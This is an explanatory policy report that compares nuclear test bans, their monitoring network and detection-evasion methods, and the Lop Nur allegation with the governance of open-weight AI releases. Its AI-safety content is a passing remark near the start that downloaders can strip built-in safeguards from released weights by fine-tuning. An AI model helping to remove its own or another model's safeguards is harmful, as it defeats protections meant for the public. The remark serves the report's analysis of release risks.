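# Nuclear test bans as a precedent for governing open-weight AI releases

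## What are the two acts being compared, and which treaties cover nuclear tests?

A nuclear test ban is an agreement in which states promise not to set off nuclear explosions, either anywhere or in certain places such as the atmosphere. Governments have agreed to several since 1963, and nuclear explosions, once routine, have become very rare. People who study how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often look to nuclear history for precedents. The test bans are particularly relevant to whether a company should publish an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. On the face of it, setting off a nuclear explosion and publishing weights are both acts that other people notice and nobody can take back.

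### What a nuclear test is for

A nuclear test explosion is a detonation that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Its yield is the energy it releases, measured in tons or kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. States have set off more than 2,000 of these explosions, and the United States set off more than half of them, according to Daryl Kimball, a campaigner for the bans, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

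States test mainly to find out whether a design works. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* contrasts testing, which verifies how a weapon performs, with treaties that cap how many weapons a state has. A state that cannot test can still build copies of a warhead it has already tested, but it will have trouble trusting a new one. That is why the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) credits the taboo on testing with holding back more advanced designs.

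Tests also produce data, and some countries have much less of it than others. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reported a warning from specialists that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge.

A nuclear test can also announce that a state has the bomb. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that deterrence and prestige, two of the most likely reasons for wanting the bomb, are also reasons to let others know about it. The incentive is not universal. Baker notes that Israel and South Africa, two of the ten states that most observers think have acquired nuclear weapons, were not eager to disclose them.

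### What a weight release is

Many people use AI through a hosted model, where the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests to it. The developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse, repair a fault or switch the model off. In a weight release, the developer publishes the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own machines, and the developer has none of those controls over the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, divides the risk into two parts: nobody can recall released weights, and users can bypass the built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning (training the model further on examples they choose).

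Developers still have good reasons to release weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* lists some: startups, teachers and governments get tools that would otherwise be unavailable, and independent researchers can study and stress-test a model directly. According to the same article, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it judged by its own internal framework, without outside oversight, that the model was not substantially more dangerous than what was already available. Within weeks the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly.

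The comparison is already flawed here, because releasing a model's weights gives everyone the model, whereas a nuclear test gives data to the tester and only news of the test to everyone else. In that respect, a release is more like distributing weapons than testing one, and states have never offered nuclear weapons to anyone who wanted them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that even Sastry and colleagues, who adapt the logic of uranium controls to AI chips, see no direct nuclear parallel to the spread of released weights.

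### The treaties, from 1963 to 1996

The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) of 1963, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, is in force and bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It does not ban underground tests, and IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the nuclear-weapon states continued testing underground and developing new weapons.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 applied only to the United States and the Soviet Union. It limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty was still stalled in the US Senate in the Reagan years, amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* Both countries eventually ratified it, as the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*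 records.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) covers everything the earlier two left out. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which needs consensus to adopt a text, stopped on 9 August 1996 without reaching it. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. Article I bans member states from setting off any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for some other purpose, and from helping or encouraging anyone else to do so (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

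Kimball reports that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) all take the test ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, however small the explosion. Specialists call this the zero-yield reading. It allows experiments on warhead materials as long as no such reaction starts.

Legally, though, the CTBT is in limbo. A state first signs a treaty and then ratifies it, usually through its legislature, and only ratification makes the state a full party. The CTBT enters into force only when 44 states listed in an annex, all of them "nuclear-capable" when the negotiators drew up the list, have done both. One refusal is enough to block it. By September 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*,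 but a conference declaration that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published puts the number of ratifications among the 44 at only 35. The nine missing states are:

- India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed;
- the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified;
- Russia, which ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia said its own withdrawal was a way to "mirror" the American position. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia, as a signatory, still has a duty not to act against the treaty's object and purpose.

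The treaty's worldwide network of sensors already operates, but international inspectors cannot search a suspected site because the treaty is not in force. States have mostly kept to the ban anyway. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests. Both deny it, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The comprehensive ban is therefore a precedent for a norm that states observe without being full parties to a working treaty. That may be the more useful kind of precedent for AI, since AI developers have no treaty either.

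### The comparison as an argument

The comparison is easy to accept or dismiss when stated loosely, so this section breaks it into steps. Each step is followed by the question, in italics, that tests it later in the report.

1. The act is visible: soon afterwards, outsiders know that it happened and who did it. *How are nuclear tests detected, and which ones could be missed? Is a weight release as visible and as irreversible as a nuclear test?*
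2. Nobody can undo the act. *Is a weight release as visible and as irreversible as a nuclear test?*
3. Punishing the actor afterwards restores nothing. *What happened to states that tested, or were seen preparing to?*
4. So others must secure restraint before the act. *Can a ban work when one violation may be enough?*
5. States managed this for nuclear tests. *Why did the 1958 moratorium collapse and the 1963 treaty last? What has kept the major powers from testing since the 1990s?*
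6. Therefore AI developers might manage it for weights. *Do AI developers have the reasons for restraint that states had? What would an agreement on weight releases borrow from the test bans?*

Because nuclear explosions are visible, each state can refrain from testing as long as the others do, expecting to find out if one of them breaks the agreement. Visibility doesn't prevent a test, though, so it helps only if finding out afterwards is soon enough. A state still has time to respond after one foreign test, perhaps with a test of its own, but there may be little left to protect after one release of a sufficiently dangerous model.

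A penalty cannot remove fallout or recall released model weights, but the threat of one is a way to secure restraint beforehand and may have prevented other nuclear tests.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. The states' restraint shows that restraint is possible for states, with their particular fears, rivals and stocks of old test data. Extending this to AI companies requires assuming that whatever held the states back has some counterpart for a company. There may be no such counterpart for a company that earns money or reputation from releasing weights.

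### The wider debate over nuclear analogies

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology focus on something other than test bans. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found that they often discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons. It does much of this work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the NPT, the IAEA and the chemical weapons regime as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

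The critics have the same target. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), a comment for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis argue that inspectors can control nuclear weapons because the weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave measurable traces. They contrast this with AI, which is general-purpose software and is even harder to contain when it is open source. They also saw no hard evidence in 2023 that AI posed an existential risk. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that even a crude bomb transforms a state's strategic position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, so there is no single threshold to guard. It argues that chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but that smugglers move them and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

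In *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024), Klyman and Piliero accept that chips are a physical bottleneck, at least for training. But they object that private firms in many countries build AI (firms produced 51 notable models in 2023, while governments produced two) and that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

Less of this applies to a test ban than one might expect. AI's lack of an equivalent to uranium matters if the aim is to stop others from possessing a technology, but a test ban forbids an act and leaves existing weapons in place. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend rules against specific acts where containment fails, and cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. Afina and Lewis would rather copy the US drug regulator, with staged launches,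 audits and risk assessments, which would also impose controls before release.

The lack of a natural threshold is a real difficulty, but nuclear negotiators faced it too. The 1974 treaty set its limit at 150 kilotons on a continuous scale, and RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that states also had to negotiate the boundary between peaceful and dangerous nuclear uses. The objections that private companies would have to exercise the restraint, and that they would give up something widely useful, both apply in full. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) thinks stigma and reciprocal restraint are worth borrowing, but names private control and ease of copying among the limits.

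A few writers bring test bans into the AI debate. Baker's study of how states verify nuclear agreements includes four test-ban treaties alongside the IAEA. It concludes that the difficulty of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to about that of tasks states have already handled, if they first develop secure ways to inspect chips and set up a modest verification system to build on. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from the talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the 1963 ban in its notes to Article IV, which limits the size of training runs.

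The forum post *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) contrasts AI development with nuclear testing. It argues that a state can hardly test a bomb unnoticed, but a developer can build advanced AI in secret, and that a pause is meaningless if nobody can detect cheating. This is a serious objection to a ban on training but a much weaker one to a ban on publishing weights, because a developer cannot offer a model to everyone and also keep it hidden.

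## How are nuclear tests detected, and which ones could be missed?

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, sends sound waves through air or water, and creates radioactive atoms. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the treaty's worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS), which has instruments to detect all three effects. The network would almost certainly detect a test of the size that states once conducted routinely. It might miss a very small one, particularly inside a large cavity, and in 2026 the United States accused China of trying to evade detection this way.

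### The network

The full plan is for 321 stations (170 seismic, 11 hydroacoustic, 60 infrasound and 80 radionuclide) and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 of these 337 facilities as certified, meaning that they met its technical standards. It certified another on 5 October, at Palmer Station in Antarctica. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, the equipment there has to stay online 98% of the time on solar power and batteries.

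Each technology works better in some environments than in others. The ratings below come from the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

| Technology | What the sensors pick up | Underground test | Underwater test | Atmospheric test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations travelling through the Earth | major | major | secondary |
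| Hydroacoustic | Sound travelling through the oceans | secondary | major | secondary |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | secondary | secondary | major |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | major | major | major |

None of the four IMS technologies helps detect an explosion in space. The academy rated electromagnetic sensors as the main tool for that. The IMS doesn't include them, but some states have them on their own satellites. Every known test since 1980 has taken place underground, so in practice detection depends mostly on the seismic stations.

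### From a tremor to a nuclear explosion

Detection starts at a single station, where software compares the strength of the most recent ground motion with that of a longer period before it. If the ratio passes a set threshold, the software records an arrival. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains that many stations are arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over a few hundred metres to tens of kilometres. Adding the sensors' signals cancels some of the noise. In theory, this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors can pick up a signal four times weaker than one sensor could, but the improvement is smaller in practice.

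The arrivals then go to a data centre in Vienna, which has to work out what caused them. Seismic waves travel at known speeds, so each arrival time limits where and when the source could have been, and with enough stations only one combination of place, depth and time fits well. Software searches the globe for such combinations and lists them for analysts to review. Kitov reports that about 60% of the events in the final bulletin start from this automatic list and the rest from other procedures, including analysts' own searches. When the network is complete, at least three of its 50 primary stations, which form its backbone, will lie within 20 degrees (roughly 2,200 kilometres) of any point on land.

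A tremor is much harder to locate when only one array records it. The tiny differences in when the waves reach each sensor give a rough direction, and the time between the arrival of the faster compressional waves and the slower shear waves gives a rough distance.

Analysts must then tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively more shear waves. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave and check the depth of the event, since ten kilometres down is too deep to drill a test chamber. They also measure surface waves, which are usually weaker for an explosion than for an earthquake of the same magnitude.

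Mines often set off large chemical charges, which can look much like a small nuclear test in seismic records. Radioactive xenon can show which it was, because splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces several radioactive forms of the gas, while earthquakes and chemical explosives produce none. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep up through cracked rock, and the wind may carry it to a monitoring station. Two of the useful forms have half-lives of about nine hours and five days, so detecting them points to a recent source.

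Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts have to compare the proportions of its isotopes and trace the wind backwards to rule out those sources. Finding no xenon is also weak evidence that no test took place, since a well-sealed test may leak none that reaches a sensor. The network recorded North Korea's 2009 test seismically but found no xenon from it.

### Estimating the yield

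Seismologists estimate yield from the body-wave magnitude, written mb, which they calculate from the size of the compressional waves at distant stations. One published relation for explosions in hard rock is:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

Here Y is the yield in kilotons. The scale is logarithmic, so ten times the yield adds only 0.75 to the magnitude.

North Korea's test of September 2017 had a body-wave magnitude (mb) of about 6.1. Using the formula mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield in kilotons), that corresponds to a yield of roughly 160 kilotons. The uncertainty is large even for such a strong signal, since a magnitude error of 0.2 would lower the estimate to about 85 kilotons or raise it to about 290.

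The relation also varies between test sites, so a formula that works at one can be badly wrong at another. Soft or porous rock absorbs more of the energy, deeper burial changes the signal, and the temperature of the rock far below the site affects how much the wave weakens as it travels.

In the 1980s, this problem contributed to arguments over Soviet cheating that held up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited tests to 150 kilotons. The United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada, but the rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and weakens seismic waves more than the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. A Soviet test therefore produced a higher magnitude than an American test of equal yield. The difference was around 0.35 magnitude units, so a formula based on Nevada tests made a Soviet explosion look almost three times as large as it was.

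In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to measure one explosion at its test site. The American team used a cable buried close to the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield without any assumption about distant seismic waves. The two sides could then compare the magnitude with a direct measurement, which left them much less to argue about. They agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

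### Hiding an explosion

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) judged that, apart from testing below the detection level, only two ways of evading the network deserved serious discussion. One is mine masking, in which a state times a nuclear explosion to coincide with a large mining blast. The other is decoupling, in which it explodes the device in a large underground cavity.

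In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, and much of the shock passes into the ground. If the device explodes in a cavity instead, the pressure spreads out before it reaches the wall. In a large enough cavity, the wall flexes and springs back without cracking or being crushed. The National Research Council calls such an explosion fully decoupled. It still sends out seismic waves, but making the cavity larger does not weaken them further.

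Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports the council's figures for how much an underground cavity can reduce a test's apparent yield. The largest reduction on record, in a salt dome, was a factor of 70. The council expected a factor of 20 to 40 for a cavity in rock. Long, tunnel-like chambers are easier to dig but less effective, and Kitov cites chemical explosions in such chambers where the reduction was a factor of about 5 to 10.

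The method works. The United States tried it in a Mississippi salt dome in a test called Sterling, and Kitov writes that the Soviet Union used it at Azgir to hide one nuclear explosion from every seismic station outside the country.

Decoupling, which means muffling a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, is difficult on any scale. For a 1-kiloton explosion in salt, the National Research Council based its calculation on a cavity about 25 metres in radius and a kilometre underground. Digging it would mean removing around 65,000 cubic metres of salt, and the volume grows in proportion to the yield. Large decoupling factors at yields above a few kilotons are probably realistic only in salt domes. Multiplying the network's detection limit of about 500 tons by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 would suggest that a state could hide 10 to 20 kilotons in rock, but a 10-kiloton test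 would need a cavity with ten times the volume of the 1-kiloton one, and that cavity would have to hold its shape in hard rock.

Leaking gas can also expose a hidden test. Kitov notes that gas can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers missed, whereas thick salt seals it in. The explosion may also be larger than planned. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, describe a 1957 American safety test, Coulomb-C, that unexpectedly produced 500 tons and forced an evacuation of much of the surrounding test area. A state that made the same mistake in a cavity built for 50 tons might well reveal its test.

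The 500-ton figure describes what the IMS can detect in general, and corresponds to about mb 4.2 by the formula above. Smaller explosions can be detected at known test sites, where seismologists use recordings of earlier events as templates and search the data for the same pattern at a much lower strength. Kitov puts the improvement at about a factor of ten. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which estimated that templates may reveal underground explosions at known sites down to a few tons or less. Detection depends on access to the data, and PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the US State Department complained in 2020 that China had blocked the flow of data from its sensors.

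### The Lop Nur allegation

The US has long been suspicious of activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), US intelligence analysts saw preparations there in 2001 and seem to have disagreed about whether China was planning low-yield tests or experiments without a chain reaction, which the test ban permits. Liang writes that an August 2019 State Department report expressed concern about the site but did not conclude that China had violated the ban.

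On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a "yield-producing" nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT.

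On the same day, the head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, said in a statement that the IMS could detect explosions of about 500 tons and above, and had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time (CTBTO, 2026). He added that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

China denied the accusation. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), Ambassador Li Song argued that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless. He also accused Washington of inventing a pretext for resuming its own tests. Floyd's statement doesn't go as far as Li suggested, because a network that reliably detects explosions of 500 tons cannot rule out one of 50 tons.

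On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he placed at Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. He said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He would not give a yield or say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic data.

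Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that the station, PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's own network. In a second statement, Floyd said that the IMS had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at 9:18 UTC that day, but that they were far below 500 tons and the data alone could not establish their cause.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the two events only in his second statement. The statements are compatible on a careful reading, because the first addressed reports of tests in the hundreds of tons and denied only that anything looked like a nuclear explosion. But the first statement left many people thinking the network had recorded nothing.

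The two tremors are hard to interpret. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* explains that a pair of closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. The coordinates Floyd gave are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi notes that they lie well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. These distances are only weak evidence against a cavity collapse or a test at Lop Nur, because the locations of such weak signals are very uncertain.

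The most useful independent opinion came from NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests. It found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time of the alleged test, with compressional waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. Liang quotes NORSAR's warning that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, which is a particular concern when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

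Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They consider this inconclusive because the site is large and a test in an existing tunnel might leave nothing visible from above. They also found a magnitude 4.1 earthquake in the US catalogue for that day, but it was about 200 kilometres away and 10 kilometres deep.

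Kitov used the template method to reprocess three days of IMS data for the region, with 76 earlier events as templates. He had the date of the alleged test but not the time of day. The official bulletin listed one event in that area on 22 June, an hour and twenty minutes after the alleged test and almost certainly the earthquake that Rodgers and Bermudez describe. Kitov found 30 candidate events over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June, but did not identify any as the alleged test. Most occurred at times of day and in places that suggested mining or other industry. An analyst who is sure that a weak signal in this region came from an explosion therefore still has to rule out an industrial blast.

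### How large could it have been?

If the 2020 event was a fully coupled explosion, the formula gives a yield of about 5 tons for its magnitude of 2.75. Osugi cites a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tons. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology work, told Brumfiel the yield was "perhaps tens of tons". If China decoupled the explosion, the true yield would be higher by the factors given earlier.

| Setting | Decoupling factor | Yield, starting from 5 tons | Yield, starting from 3–15 tons |
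|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly packed in rock | 1 | 5 tons | 3–15 tons |
| Tunnel-like chamber | 5–10 | 25–50 tons | 15–150 tons |
| Large cavity in rock | 20–40 | 100–200 tons | 60–600 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 350 tons | 210–1,050 tons |

These figures are rough because seismologists fitted the formula to explosions of kilotons and more, far above 5 tons, and because a magnitude from one regional station may not match the mb scale. For comparison, the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) lists ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. The weakest was more than two magnitude units above the 2020 event, so its ground motion was over a hundred times as large.

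The yield estimate depends on the geology of Lop Nur, and the sources disagree about it. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. Liang writes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. A salt lake on the surface does not mean there is a thick salt dome underground, so the decoupling factors for rock seem the safer assumption. With those factors, the yield would be around 100 to 200 tons, if there was a test and China built a proper cavity for it.

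China would have had reasons to test in secret. It has conducted only 45 known tests, far fewer than the United States, and it is expanding its arsenal quickly. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) argues that having so little test data gives China a strong incentive to collect more. Rodgers and Bermudez list several possible purposes, including developing safer or smaller warheads and learning to recognize other countries' decoupled tests. They also suggest that a safety experiment could have accidentally produced a nuclear yield.

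The United States may have better, secret evidence. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a March 2026 *Washington Post* report that US intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very-low-yield tests. The public evidence makes a small explosion near Lop Nur plausible but doesn't prove that it was nuclear. Osugi points out that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces, the one kind of evidence that would have settled the question.

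### The dispute over zero yield

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a test. The recognised nuclear-weapon states share the zero-yield reading, but Rodgers and Bermudez object that the treaty has no agreed definition of a test and that the line is technically hard to draw. Both can be true, because the negotiators did not write their understanding into the text.

Experiments close to the line between permitted and banned are difficult to verify. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States does this in tunnels in Nevada. In a hydronuclear experiment, the material briefly sustains a chain reaction before it flies apart. The treaty bans this, at least on the zero-yield reading. The nuclear energy released can be tiny compared with that of the chemical explosives,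 so no one can tell from a distant seismometer which kind of experiment took place.

The ban is therefore much stricter than the network can check. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if the US administration insists on testing, the major powers could agree to allow very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under transparent monitoring. That would bring the rule closer to what the instruments can measure, though they admit it would weaken the norm. Governments would also argue about whether a given explosion was 400 tons or 700, much as they argued about the 150-kiloton limit in the 1980s. A limit of zero at least makes any proven nuclear explosion a violation.

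### Inspections and site visits

The CTBT provides for on-site inspections because its negotiators expected unclear signals. Osugi writes that if the treaty were in force, the United States could first ask China for an explanation, directly or through the CTBTO. It could also request an inspection, which would need votes from at least 30 of the 51 states on the CTBTO's executive council. Inspectors would then look for radioactive gas, aftershocks and signs of digging. States, not the CTBTO's staff, would make the final judgement on what had happened.

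An inspection has to start soon after a suspected test, because most of the gases that would reveal a nuclear explosion decay within days or weeks. It also has to start in roughly the right place, because the treaty limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres, with no more than 50 kilometres between any two points. A single inspection could not have covered both locations that Floyd gave for June 2020. Inspectors would have had to choose one, probably with the help of satellite images or other intelligence.

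Under another provision, states are asked to report chemical explosions of 300 tons or more so that nobody mistakes them for nuclear tests. Osugi thinks such notices might have prevented the suspicion over Lop Nur, but that seems doubtful because a mining blast as strong as the 2020 signal would have been far below that threshold.

With the treaty not in force, governments have looked for substitutes. In October 2026, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that China raised the idea first, and *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for it. According to *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, the officials had talked about test sites as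 well as laboratories, but the contacts were informal and had produced no agreement, and Reuters could not confirm the report.

Rodgers and Bermudez had proposed something similar months earlier, with visits to the Russian, Chinese and American test sites. A visit now could hardly settle what happened in June 2020, because any short-lived radioactive gas has decayed. But it could show whether a tunnel contains a large cavity, and regular visits with instruments would make a future test harder to hide. The 1988 experiment is an encouraging precedent, although both governments openly carried out the explosions being measured.

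The United States is also trying to improve detection from a distance. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, along with harmless amounts of radioactive tracer. The NNSA (2026) says the aim was to learn how a decoupled explosion registers on seismic, sound, electromagnetic and gas sensors. China says the accusation behind this work is "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026).

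### What "detectable" means

The IMS's detection limit is about 500 tons, the figure Floyd gave in February 2026. His October 2025 claim, in a statement by the CTBTO (2025), that the IMS "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" overstated its ability. A state that tests above that limit in the ordinary way should expect the world to know within hours, as it did after all six North Korean tests. The chances of detecting a smaller test depend on the rock, the cavity and the distance to the nearest good station.

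Tests below the detection limit can still be useful. According to Liang's summary of the National Research Council's analysis, explosions under 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a state can work on better implosion designs and try out compact warheads. A state willing to dig a large cavity and risk a leak could use decoupling to hide tests across much of that range. Developing a powerful new thermonuclear weapon would normally take larger explosions, which are much harder to hide.

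A test above about 500 tons is almost certain to be exposed unless the tester manages to decouple it. A smaller test may be detectable only as a faint signal that a station records, which one government calls a nuclear test, another calls a fabrication, and independent seismologists cannot identify.

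## Why did the 1958 moratorium collapse and the 1963 treaty last?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty requiring it. The halt lasted almost three years, and more nuclear tests took place in 1962, soon after it ended, than in any other year. In 1963 the same three governments signed the PTBT, and none of them has tested in the atmosphere since. But the treaty required much less than the moratorium had, because it allowed underground tests, and the three governments went on to conduct more than a thousand of them.

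### A halt without a treaty

Nuclear testing stopped in 1958 after reaching its highest level yet. Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, counts 116 explosions that year, more than in the two previous years combined. In March, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its own tests, which put pressure on the American president, Dwight Eisenhower, to respond. He already worried about his country's image. In 1954 he had told his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

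In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study whether anyone could monitor a test ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to 1 kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to 5 kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open, if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries then hurried to fit in more tests before the deadline.

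The Soviet Union kept testing after the 1958 moratorium began. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared on 7 November that this released the United States from its offer to suspend tests, but he kept to the offer anyway "for the time being". The Soviet tests soon stopped, and no country set off a nuclear explosion in 1959.

The promises then got weaker. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt only to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not resume testing until another country did, as *Time* reported. Two days before the American extension ran out, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States "free to resume" testing and promised only to announce any resumption in advance.

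France had made no promise to stop testing. It exploded its first device in Algeria on 13 February 1960 and two more that year, all in the atmosphere. On a literal reading, these tests met the Soviet condition for resuming. But the Soviet Union did not resume until 18 months after the first French test, so the French tests are a poor explanation for its decision.

The negotiators came close to a treaty that spring. They agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests, with a moratorium to cover those. They left the number of inspections each country would accept and the length of the moratorium to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement disappeared.

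### September 1961

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so 49 hours later, according to *Time*. On 5 September Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). By the first American test in mid-September, the Soviet Union had carried out at least ten. Kennedy had also offered a ban on all tests that produce fallout, but Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, turned it down. The United States resumed atmospheric testing in the spring of 1962.

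Fedchenko counts 59 Soviet tests in the last four months of 1961, 58 of them in the atmosphere. The largest released 50 megatons, more than any other test listed in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), a report by the UN's radiation committee, UNSCEAR. Worldwide, there were 71 tests in 1961 and 178 in 1962, including 96 by the United States and 79 by the Soviet Union in 1962.

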